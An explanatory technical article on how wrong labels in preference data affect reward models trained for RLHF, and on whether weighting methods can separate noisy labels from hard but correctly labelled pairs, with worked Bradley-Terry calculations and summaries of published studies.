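# Down-weighting noisy preference data when training reward models, and the risk to hard but valid examples

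## What is a reward model trained on, and what makes a pair noisy or hard?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's responses, with higher scores for better ones. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. The reward model learns what "better" means from preference pairs, each of which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as better. People and language models each supply many of these labels, and some of the labels are wrong.

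One remedy for bad labels is to multiply the training loss of each example, or of a whole dataset, by a non-negative data weight, and to choose small weights for data that seem harmful. But a correct label on a hard pair can resemble a wrong label on an easy one. A method that down-weights the wrong label may therefore also down-weight the hard pair, so that the reward model learns less from examples that are still useful for training.

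### The preference pair and the Bradley-Terry loss

RLHF has two steps. Developers first fit the reward model to the preference pairs. Then the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody reads most of those responses, so errors in the reward model pass into the language model. Pan, Yang and colleagues argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) that this second step amplifies the errors, because the language model shifts towards whatever the reward model overrates. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Its loss has the same form as the reward model's, so experiments on noisy pairs under DPO are also relevant to reward models.

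The standard loss goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The margin m is the score of the labelled winner minus the score of the labelled loser. The Bradley-Terry model turns the margin into a probability that the winner wins, σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). Equal scores give 50%, and a margin of 1.5 gives 82%. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

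loss = −log σ(m).

The derivative of this loss with respect to the margin is −σ(−m). Each training step therefore pushes the margin of a pair upwards with a strength of σ(−m), the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite label. For the parameters θ of the model, the chain rule gives

gradient = −σ(−m) × (∇r(x, winner) − ∇r(x, loser)).

The first factor sets how strongly the pair affects the parameters, and the bracket sets the direction in which they move. The same σ(−m) factor appears in the DPO gradient given by Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*.

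Some invented pairs, with invented margins, show what the loss can and cannot reveal.

| Pair | Margin | Loss | Pull on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pair, correct label | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Nearly equal responses, correct label | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Nearly equal responses, wrong label | −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Easy pair, wrong label | −1.5 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| Worse response looks better, correct label | −1.5 | 1.70 | 0.82 |

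The fourth row could be a pair for the question of how many days a leap year has, with "366" and "365" as the responses and a label that wrongly marks "365" as the winner. The reward model correctly scores "366" higher by 1.5. In the fifth row, the prompt asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin. One response is a single line that warns of bleeding and tells the user to ask a doctor first. The other is a well-formatted page of reassuring dosage advice. The label correctly marks the warning as the winner, but the reward model scores the page higher by 1.5. Loss and pull depend only on the margin, so they are the same in both rows. A cut-off on the loss, the simplest noise filter, therefore keeps both pairs or discards both.

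The two pairs do differ in the bracket of the gradient. Training the model to score "365" above "366" should make it worse on other factual questions, while training it to score a true warning above polished bad advice should make it better on other medical questions. Developers can't tell which will happen from the pair alone, so most weighting methods rely on a validation set, a collection of held-out pairs used to check whether training on an example helps.

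### Where wrong labels come from

A pair is noisy if its label is wrong by the standard that the developers want the reward model to learn. The simplest cause is a slip, as when an annotator prefers the first of two lentil soup recipes but clicks on the second. People seldom catch these slips afterwards. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online annotators to compare responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 training pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness released by the AI company Anthropic. On four of each person's 20 trials, the next page showed the response the person had rejected, presented it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Annotators noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. The experiment can't be used to estimate how often slips occur, because Wu made the swaps, but it suggests that asking annotators to explain their choice is a weak check.

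Careless and automated voters also produce noisy pairs. A visitor to a public comparison site might always pick the left-hand answer to get to the next screen, or a script might vote thousands of times to push one company's model up a ranking. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses 155,577 ordinary votes from Arena, a site where users compare the answers of different models, and 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users.

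Language models that act as judges make more regular errors than distracted people, who err in either direction. A biased judge might consistently prefer a page-long proof that contains a false step to a correct two-line proof, and a reward model can learn this error as if it were a rule. Pan and colleagues list this preference for verbose but false answers among the sources of noise. Errors can also come from the software around the judge. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with ratings from a language model. Correcting the ratings changed the winner in nearly half of the examples, and manual inspection revealed the bug months after release.

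Finally, a label can become wrong when developers pool datasets with different criteria. Suppose a prompt asks how to open a locked car without the key. Annotators told to reward helpfulness prefer the instructions, and annotators told to reward harmlessness prefer the refusal. Each label is right by its own standard, but one must be wrong by whichever standard the developers adopt for the pooled data. Fujisawa and colleagues found a similar problem when they read the HH-RLHF pairs that their method had flagged as mislabelled. Many had prompts that a model should refuse, but both responses gave the information anyway, so annotators had no consistent way to rank them.

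### Where valid difficulty comes from

Some pairs are hard even though the label is right, such as close pairs, where the two responses are nearly equal in quality. For example, both responses might name Canberra as the capital of Australia, with one correctly adding that the city was purpose-built. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) compared datasets and found many more pairs with near-identical text in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. Both responses in HH-RLHF were written by language models of the same family. Shen et al. also cite earlier work in which annotators agreed less when the responses were closer in quality, so honest labeling errors are more common in close pairs.

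In a misleading pair the worse response looks better on the surface, as with the warfarin question. Noise elsewhere in the data can make such pairs even harder. Wu measured a correlation of 0.16 between response length and reward score with clean labels, and 0.29 with 30% of the labels flipped at random. Wu did not test misleading pairs separately, but these figures suggest that a reward model trained on noisy labels, because it relies more on length, would score a short correct answer even lower relative to a long wrong one. The pair's margin would then be more negative, making the pair look more like a labelling error.

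The remaining case is a pair on a rare topic. For example, a linguist might label a pair on the Faroese subjunctive when no other training data covers Faroese grammar. One response may be much better than the other and the label indisputable, but the reward model has little relevant data, so its margin is close to arbitrary.

### When informed people disagree

Some preference labels are neither right nor wrong. The data in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) include a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and people who read both carefully can still disagree about which they prefer.

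Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotations for two datasets, which publishers usually merge into one label. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators picked different winners, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. They drew up a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs per dataset, and three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each to check that they applied the list the same way. Agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

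| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
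| Errors and hallucinations in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than annotator error. Their percentages come from small samples, and errors in the responses contributed to a quarter of the HelpSteer2 cases, but the large role of style and ambiguity is hard to attribute to carelessness.

Ordinary reward models do not capture this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained several on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct language model. One that learned to predict ratings from 1 to 5 separated the two responses by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed, 0.86 where most had called a tie, and 1.22 where preferences diverged. They then tested whether a small score gap could identify diverging pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect detection, Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49.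 A reward model that predicted a mean and a variance for each response, trained on all the individual judgements, scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 with no loss in ordinary accuracy. A version that predicted the full distribution of ratings scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These detectors are weak, and training them requires several annotations per pair, which most public datasets lack.

How to weight a diverging pair is a policy choice. The label favoring the 356-word response will be treated as an error if the validation set's annotators like short answers, and as sound if they have other preferences.

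### How many labels are wrong

The usual estimate of the noise rate in preference data is 20 to 40%. It comes from a table of previously published rates in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). Crowd workers erred on 19 to 37% of the pairs in one dialogue benchmark. Among automated labellers, language models had rates from 15% to about 41% depending on the task, and reward models had rates from 21 to 37%. Most of these numbers measure disagreement with a reference, such as an expert or a human majority, so they count close and diverging pairs along with real mistakes. The rates of agreement between annotators that Shen and colleagues quote, 73% on general instructions and 76% on summaries, have the same weakness.

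Newer methods try to identify wrong labels directly, but their estimates for HH-RLHF disagree. Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that about 25% of its labels are wrong. Their loss multiplies each pair's gradient by σ(m) raised to a power, normally 2, so pairs with very negative margins barely affect training. They then use the share of the data that the trained model has not fitted as their estimate of the share of wrong labels. In a test on film reviews, this estimate was accurate up to 20% flipped labels but was only 24% when the true share was 40%. It was nearly exact on a hand-cleaned version of HH-RLHF with artificial flips. The deeper problem is that the method assumes a good model gives negligible probability to wrong labels and high probability to right ones. Both pairs with a margin of −1.5 in the first table would keep about 3% of their gradient, so under this assumption the misleading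 pair is treated as mislabeled.

Pan and colleagues get 39% for the same dataset, HH-RLHF. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags examples whose labels conflict with a classifier's predictions. It also flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF (safety ratings by people and models), 3.6% of HelpSteer (human ratings), 6.1% of UltraFeedback and 48% of SHP (votes on Reddit posts). No one verified these flags. Pan and colleagues also treat each response on its own, and they count 321,600 examples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice its number of training pairs. A decent answer that lost to a better one is labelled "rejected", and a classifier that doesn't see the better answer will tend to predict a different label. This may partly explain why Cleanlab flagged far more of the datasets built from comparisons than of those built from ratings.

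The annotators in Wu's study agreed with the published HH-RLHF labels on 56.1% of pairs, compared with 63% for the researchers and annotators who made the dataset. The figures for this one dataset are therefore 25%, 39% and 44%, and each mixes wrong labels with hard pairs in a different proportion.

### How much damage wrong labels do

Random flips do less harm than one might expect because they shrink the margin m without changing its sign, as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, and accuracy depends only on the sign. If a share p of the labels in a group of similar pairs has flipped, the average loss over the group is −(1−p) log σ(m) − p log σ(−m). This is lowest where σ(m) = 1−p, or m = log((1−p)/p). The best margin is 2.2 with 10% of the labels flipped and 0.85 with 30%, and it reaches zero only at 50%.

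Experiments match this fairly well. Shen and colleagues trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four datasets and flipped 30% of the labels. The models kept 79 to 95% of their peak accuracy, and their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. Keeping only 79% is a large loss, because a model that guesses still gets half of the pairs right. If the peak were 70%, for example, accuracy would fall to about 55%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), the average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 0.843 to 0.804 when random noise corrupted 25% of the labels, and the decline became steep only at much higher rates.

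Accuracy can stay stable while a reward model loses signal, though. On HH-RLHF, Wu found that flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The average margin halved at 16% wrong labels in a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% in one with 2 billion. Wu also drew 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selected the one with the highest reward, and graded it with a reward model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of flipped labels rose and disappeared at 50%, even though the corrupted models' own scores for the selected responses kept rising.

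Gao and colleagues did a careful early study of how noise affects the language model itself. They used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and helpful dialogue, and treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true scores. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote eight responses per prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs by the true scores and then corrupted 5 to 50% of the labels in three ways. Random noise flipped every pair with equal probability. Stochastic noise chose each label at random, with odds that depended on the gap in true scores, so close pairs flipped most often. Gaussian noise added random error to the scores before comparing them. After DPO training, they measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model beat the model it started from.

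Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise and did harm at 50%. The three types of noise did about equal damage at the same rate, but filtering affected them differently. Gao and colleagues dropped every pair whose true scores were close together. With stochastic and Gaussian noise, this raised the win rate, even at a threshold that discarded more than half of the pairs. With random noise, it didn't help, because the remaining pairs were as noisy as before. The filter also used the true scores, which no developer has. The models are old and small by today's standards, but the study remains useful for showing that removing hard pairs reduces the noise rate only when the noise is concentrated in them.

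Wu got a different answer on whether the location of the noise matters. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal and reversed the model's preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the flips were on the pairs with the highest margins. The two studies are compatible because they used different kinds of noise. In Gao's stochastic noise, a close pair flips with a probability below one half, so the correct label still wins on average. Wu flipped every pair in the chosen group, which teaches the model the wrong preference on those pairs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) is harder to reconcile with Wu, because it found that flipping labels in the fifth of the data with the lowest preference strength improved the reward model. Those labels may have been mostly wrong already. If so, the pairs with the lowest margins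 can be mainly errors in one dataset and mainly valid close pairs in another, and a developer cannot tell which from the ranking alone.

### Why developers pool datasets, and why they weight them

Clean preference data is scarce and narrow, which makes it hard to avoid noise by training on one clean dataset. Driss and colleagues, for example, use 3,547 expert-level preferences alongside 155,577 general votes. Shen and colleagues got the best results on chat from UltraFeedback, on reasoning from HH-RLHF and on safety from PKU-SafeRLHF. A larger dataset did not make up for a poor match to the task, and 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF could outperform 140,000 from HH-RLHF. A developer who wants one reward model for chat, reasoning and safety therefore has good reason to combine datasets, but the combined data will contain the errors and conflicting criteria of its sources.

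A filter keeps or deletes each pair in the combined data. A data weight instead multiplies the loss of pair i by w_i before the losses are summed. Setting w = 0 deletes a pair, and a developer can use values above 1 to emphasise some data. Suppose ten pairs all have a margin of −1.5, and six of them are mislabelled while four are misleading but correct. Deleting all ten throws away four good labels. Keeping them leaves six wrong labels that each pull with a strength of 0.82. A weight of 0.3 cuts every pull to about 0.25, which limits the harm from the six and keeps some of the signal from the four, and the developer can change the weight later as the evidence changes. But a weight shared by all ten pairs does not separate the two groups. The wrong labels still outnumber the correct ones six to four, and the correct labels lose 70% of their influence.

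## Can a wrong label be told from a hard example by the labels alone?

To treat the six wrong labels and the four correct ones differently, a developer needs some sign of which is which. Collecting more votes can provide one only if the developer knows how often the annotators err. In that case, a label that nine in ten annotators reject is probably a mistake, and an even split probably means the pair is close. Without a known error rate, a split could also come from careless voting on an easy pair, and further votes from the same people can't rule that out.

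### How flips change the votes

Take one prompt with two responses, A and B. Let η (eta) be the probability that a competent judge prefers A, so that an easy pair might have η = 0.9 and a close pair η = 0.6. Suppose that a slip then flips the recorded label with probability ε (epsilon). A recorded label favours A in two cases. Either the judge preferred A and no flip occurred, with probability (1 − ε)η, or the judge preferred B and a flip occurred, with probability ε(1 − η). The observed rate of A-labels is the sum,

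q = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η) = (1 − 2ε)η + ε.

With η = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, q is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.66.

The reward model learns q, because it only has the recorded labels. As in the earlier calculation with flipped labels, the loss is lowest where the predicted probability matches the recorded share, so the score of A minus the score of B settles at log(q / (1 − q)), the logit of q. Flips therefore move the learned score gap from logit(η) to logit(q), here from 2.20 to 0.66. (That the gap and q are both 0.66 is a coincidence.)

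The response preferred under clean labels is still preferred under noisy ones as long as ε is below one half, because q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(η − ½). Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved a general version in which the flip rate can differ from pair to pair, provided it stays below one half and does not depend on which response is really better. The best classifier for the noisy labels is then also the best for the clean ones. For any other classifier, the excess error on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ε) times the excess error on noisy ones, where ε is the highest flip rate. If that rate is 30%, the factor is 2.5.

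In the example, flips shrink the distance between the vote share and an even split from 0.4 to 0.16, a factor of 1 − 2ε = 0.4. The random error in a vote share falls only with the square root of the number of votes, so a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² = 6.25 times as many votes to identify the winner with the same confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, 10 clean votes or 59 noisy ones are enough to give a correct majority with at least 95% probability. The exact ratio of noisy to clean votes needed is larger for lopsided pairs and close to 6.25 for close ones.

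Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so extra votes on a pair have to come from similar pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) includes a test with 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend seen with clean labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory predicts the same trend under noise only with more comparisons, which is consistent with noise that averages out slowly.

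However, the flips preserve only which response wins, not the strength of the preference, which many filters rely on. If a developer wants to keep pairs with η above 0.8, a result of Menon and colleagues puts the matching cut-off on the noisy votes at 0.74 where 10% of labels flip and 0.62 where 30% do. Using 0.74 for every pair would discard a pair with η = 0.9 and 30% flips but keep one with η = 0.81 and 10% flips. The developer would need to know each pair's flip rate to set the cut-off correctly.

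### When the flips favour one response

Flips do more harm when they depend on which response is better. Let ε_A be the chance that a true preference for A flips, and ε_B the chance for B. Then

q = (1 − ε_A)η + ε_B(1 − η).

In the warfarin example, suppose that 90% of competent judges prefer the one-line warning. A crowd that likes good formatting might flip 70% of the labels that should favour the warning and none of those that should favour the reassuring page. The warning would then win only 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of the comparisons, and the reward model would learn a score gap (warning minus page) of −0.99. More votes from this crowd would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong answer.

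In this case, the labels that favour the warning are all correct but in the minority, while 86% of the labels that favour the page are flips. A cleaning rule that discards labels that contradict the majority would discard only correct ones.

Bias towards a position on the screen is easier to fix. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that swapping the two responses, along with the label, can reduce asymmetric noise to symmetric noise. Suppose that annotators flip 70% of their preferences for the response shown first and none for the response shown second. If each pair appears equally often in both orders, the average flip rate is 35% and q is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.35 = 0.62, so most labels still favor the right response. Swapping doesn't correct a bias towards long answers, because an answer's length doesn't depend on its position.

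### Different pairs with identical votes

Suppose 60% of the recorded labels on a pair favour A. If flips are equally likely in both directions, each combination below produces that figure.

| True preference for A (η) | Flip rate (ε) | Share of B-labels that are flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 84% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 100% |

The top row is a close pair with clean labels, such as two good lentil soup recipes. The row with η = 0.9 is an easy pair with careless labels. Each vote on either pair has a 60% chance of going to A, so any sequence of votes is equally likely for both. With a thousand votes, the developer could estimate the 60% closely but still couldn't tell which row the pair came from.

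The two pairs still need different treatment. For the soup recipes, the learned score gap, logit(0.6) = 0.41, is correct, and the labels for B are real minority judgements that should get full weight. For the easy pair, the gap should be 2.20, and 84% of the labels for B are mistakes.

The noisy labels can also leave the winner undetermined. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, built two situations in which the noisy labels on one item split evenly. For example, two-thirds of the true labels could be A, with a quarter of those flipping to B, or two-thirds could be B, with a quarter of those flipping to A. Any method that has only the noisy labels must guess between the two situations. Im and Grigas derive from this that no such method can guarantee an excess error below ρ/16, however many noisy labels it has, where ρ is an upper limit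 on the sum of the two flip rates.

They also prove that, given enough data, ordinary training on the noisy labels has an excess classification error of at most 3ρ. They conclude that plain training is already optimal and that correcting the loss or the labels is unnecessary without further assumptions. Plain training is optimal only in the sense that the lower and upper bounds both grow in proportion to ρ. At ρ = 0.3, the lower bound is about 2 percentage points and the upper bound is 90, so one method could still be far better than another.

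*Label Noise* (2024) gives a related worst-case bound for regions of the data where noise obscures most of the signal. With two classes, the unavoidable excess error is half the share of the data in those regions, or 5 percentage points if they hold a tenth of it. Real preference data may be easier than the worst case, but a weighting method can beat the bound only by using information beyond the votes.

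### Knowing how often annotators err

If the developer knows the flip rate, they can solve the formula for q to recover η. For symmetric flips, η = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With q = 0.6 and ε = 0.375, this gives 0.225/0.25 = 0.9, which identifies the easy pair. But the result is sensitive to errors in the flip rate. An estimate of 0.30 would give η = 0.75, and 0.40 would give η = 1. Pan and colleagues call methods that estimate such rates brittle for reward models, where the rates are hard to identify accurately.

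One way to estimate the flip rate is to use anchor points, which are items whose true label is certain, such as the question about the length of a leap year. If 37.5% of annotators choose "365", the flip rate on that pair is 37.5%. The estimate applies to other pairs only if annotators err at the same rate on them, and someone who knows the length of a leap year may still choose polished but wrong drug advice. The construction by Im and Grigas includes anchor points, but they don't help there because the flip rate varies between items. Without anchor points or similar information, the best classifier can be impossible to recover even if the flip rates depend only on the true label. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) covers this case.

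Another way is to compare annotators with one another. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that learns a reward together with a trust value for each annotator. Its main theorem shows that a fixed set of comparisons determines both up to a change of scale and offset, but reversing all the rewards and trust values fits the labels equally well. To choose between the two solutions, training starts every annotator at the same trust value, so the first step follows the majority. If systematically wrong annotators outnumber reliable ones, the method learns the reversed ranking. This matters for misleading pairs because most annotators may be swayed by good formatting. A single trust value per annotator also cannot represent someone who is reliable on arithmetic and unreliable on medicine.

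### Assuming a form for the noise

A developer can also rule out some rows of the table by assumption. Menon and colleagues study label noise that is highest where competent judges are split and falls as they become unanimous, which they consider reasonable for human annotators. With a further technical condition on the two flip rates, a pair with a higher q always has a higher η, so the noise preserves the order of the pairs by strength. Under this assumption, an easy pair with 37.5% flips cannot be in the same dataset as a close pair with clean labels.

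The assumption is plausible when annotators are honestly confused, but it fails for several other sources of wrong labels. A script that always votes for the left-hand answer mislabels easy pairs as often as close ones. So does a scoring bug like the one Wu described in UltraFeedback, if its effect doesn't depend on the content of the responses.

A weaker assumption sets only an upper limit on the flip rates. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (2017) uses what it calls distilled examples, whose labels match the choice of the best possible classifier on clean data. Under suitable conditions, a classifier trained on enough of them converges to that best classifier. If neither flip rate exceeds 30% and the true preference is an even split, at most 65% of the labels can favour A. So A must be better if more than 65% of the labels favour it, and B must be better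 if fewer than 35% favour A.

The ceiling proves nothing about pairs in between. A close pair with η = 0.6 and clean labels falls in that range, and so does the easy pair with 37.5% flips if the ceiling is raised to allow for it. Training only on proven pairs would therefore drop valid close pairs along with the noise. Im and Grigas note that this line of work also uses samples cleaned by human experts, which provide a different kind of information.

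### Weights learned from a clean set

Suppose experts relabel some pairs. If they choose A 90% of the time on a pair where the crowd chose it 60% of the time, the pair is easy and the crowd is careless. Bilevel optimisation uses this kind of evidence to set weights. Its inner problem trains the model on the weighted noisy data, and its outer problem picks the weights that give the lowest loss on a clean validation set.

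Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) prove in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* that, under ideal conditions, this procedure recovers what the model would have learned from clean labels. Their Theorem 1 is stated for DPO but also applies to reward models. It allows each pair to have two weights, w_A for labels that favour A and w_B for labels that favour B.

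1. On the weighted noisy labels, the best score gap is logit(q) + log(w_A / w_B).
2. On the clean validation labels, the loss is lowest at a gap of logit(η).
3. The ratio w_A / w_B can be any positive number, so some choice of weights makes the first gap equal the second. The outer problem picks it.

At the optimum, log(w_A / w_B) = logit(η) − logit(q). For the easy pair with q = 0.6 and η = 0.9, labels for A should count six times as much as labels for B. For the clean close pair, the ratio is 1. Reweighting can even recover the preference for the warning about warfarin, with a ratio of about 24.

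In Theorem 1, the learned gap depends only on the ratio of the two weights. Multiplying both by 0.3 leaves the gap unchanged, so a single weight for all the labels on a pair cannot correct the shift. In an actual reward model, all pairs share the same parameters, so a lower weight still reduces the influence of one group of pairs on the others. This effect is useful, but Theorem 1 doesn't establish it.

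The proof also needs unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit each pair independently. Qu and colleagues describe the result as "an idealized recoverability statement", since nobody knows η and q in practice. They add a two-part condition on how pairs enter the clean set, and real clean sets can violate both parts.

One requirement is that a pair's chance of entering the clean set must not depend on its true label. Developers often violate this by keeping only pairs on which experts agree. Suppose three experts judge a close pair, each choosing A with probability η = 0.6, and the developer keeps the pair only if they are unanimous. They all choose A with probability 0.216 and all choose B with probability 0.064, so A wins in 77% of the pairs that remain. Weights tuned on this set would push the score gap to 1.22 instead of the correct 0.41, making close pairs look clear to the reward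 model.

The other part, which matters more for hard examples, is that every pair must have a positive chance of entering the clean set. If a kind of pair is missing, the outer loss has no term for it, so every choice of weights is equally good for that kind. Practical methods get around this by computing weights from features such as the margin, so that what they learn on one pair applies to others. If the clean set consists mostly of easy pairs, a strongly negative margin will nearly always signal a wrong label. The method is then likely to learn to down-weight pairs with negative margins, including the correctly labelled warfarin pair.

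Clean sets can be too small to cover rare kinds of pairs. Qu and colleagues built two for comparison, although their own method does not use one. They had 256 pairs for a summarisation dataset with 92,858 training pairs, and 512 for HH-RLHF, which has 152,124. If one pair in a thousand is of some rare kind, a random set of 256 has a 77% chance of containing none, and a set of 512 has a 60% chance. Qu and colleagues sampled across text categories, which helps with rare topics but not necessarily with misleading pairs.

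Qu and colleagues also flipped a label whenever three language models all judged it to be wrong. If all three models prefer confident, well-formatted text, this step turns correct labels into wrong ones on pairs where the worse response is more confident and better formatted. The clean set would then penalise the labels it should protect. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that correct labels alone don't make a small set representative.

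### Rare pairs with no neighbours

Similar pairs elsewhere in the training data can also expose a wrong label. If one label favours "365" for the length of a leap year and hundreds of other pairs favour correct calendar facts, the model can infer the right answer from the others. The data has no similar pairs for the one on the Faroese subjunctive, so its label can't be checked this way.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models data as a mixture of many subpopulations, a few common and a long tail of rare ones. In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. An example that is the only one of its kind may come from a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of the data, in which case similar cases will turn up when the model is used and its label is worth learning. Or it may come from an outlier group so rare that it will hardly matter again.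 A learner cannot tell which from one example, so if it ignores all such examples, it loses the useful ones too.

Feldman shows that a learner's excess error is at least τ₁ times the number of singletons it fails to fit. A singleton is the only example from its subpopulation in the training data, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation seen exactly once. In one case he works out, 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then singletons. On a task with two possible labels, a learner that guesses on them adds 4 percentage points of error to an optimum of 8.5%. The excess error from not fitting singletons is negligible if hardly any subpopulations have a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of training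 examples.

Label noise reduces the expected penalty for not fitting a single example. The penalty is multiplied by the learner's confidence in the label, meaning the probability that the label is right minus the probability of the best alternative. With two labels, a 30% flip rate and no other evidence, this confidence is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so in the Zipf example the expected penalty per ignored pair falls from 0.47/n to 0.19/n. It reaches zero at a flip rate of 50%. A label on an isolated pair is therefore worth learning as long as it is more likely right than wrong, even though some of these labels will be mistakes.

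Experiments on image recognition support the theory. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang identified training examples that networks fit only by memorising them. These include outliers and mislabelled examples, but also examples that markedly improve accuracy on similar test images. On data cleaning, the survey *SoK* (2023) concludes that mislabelled samples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful samples of rare subpopulations. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) found similar behaviour for hardness and label noise, and its experiments suggest that filters based on loss or confidence can remove correctly labelled hard samples.

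Findings from image data may not apply to preference pairs. Feldman points out that typical benchmarks have little label noise, most of it on atypical examples. Estimates of label noise in preference data often run from 20 to 40%. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising label errors can hurt when noise is high, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

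Feldman's basic model also assumes that fitting a wrong label on one subpopulation has no effect on the rest. A reward model, however, may fit a wrong label on the Faroese pair by scoring long answers higher, which would affect every other topic. Correct labels may also help beyond their own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can help with new combinations of rare features. The right weight for an isolated pair depends on the size of both effects, which can't be determined from its label alone.

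## How are weights learned from a validation set?

A developer can measure one pair's effect on a reward model by training with and without it and comparing the two models on a validation set. Doing this for every pair in a pool of 155,577 would take 155,577 extra training runs. Weighting methods avoid these runs by using derivatives to estimate how the validation loss would change if a pair, or a whole dataset, counted slightly more or less. The methods differ in how many future training steps they account for and how many weights they can handle.

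### Two nested optimisation problems

Bilevel optimisation has a compact general form. Write ℓ_i(θ) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on training item i, where an item can be a single pair or a whole dataset. Write L_val(θ) for the model's average loss on the validation set. The two problems are

inner: θ*(w) = the θ that minimises Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ)

outer: w* = the w ≥ 0 that minimises L_val(θ*(w)).

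Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) stated the problem this way for image recognition in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*. They ruled out negative weights because these train the model to raise its loss on an example, which tends to make training unstable.

A model with one parameter shows how the problems interact. Suppose dataset A has loss (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 1, and dataset B has loss (θ + 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = −1. The validation loss is (θ − 0.8)²/2. If the datasets have weights w_A and w_B, the solution to the inner problem is θ* = (w_A − w_B)/(w_A + w_B). Equal weights give θ* = 0 and a validation loss of 0.32. Weights of 9 and 1 give θ* = 0.8 and a validation loss of zero, as do weights of 0.9 and 0.1, because only the ratio matters. When both weights are 1, the validation loss changes by −0.4 per unit of extra weight on A and by +0.4 per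 unit on B, so a developer starting there should increase A's weight and reduce B's.

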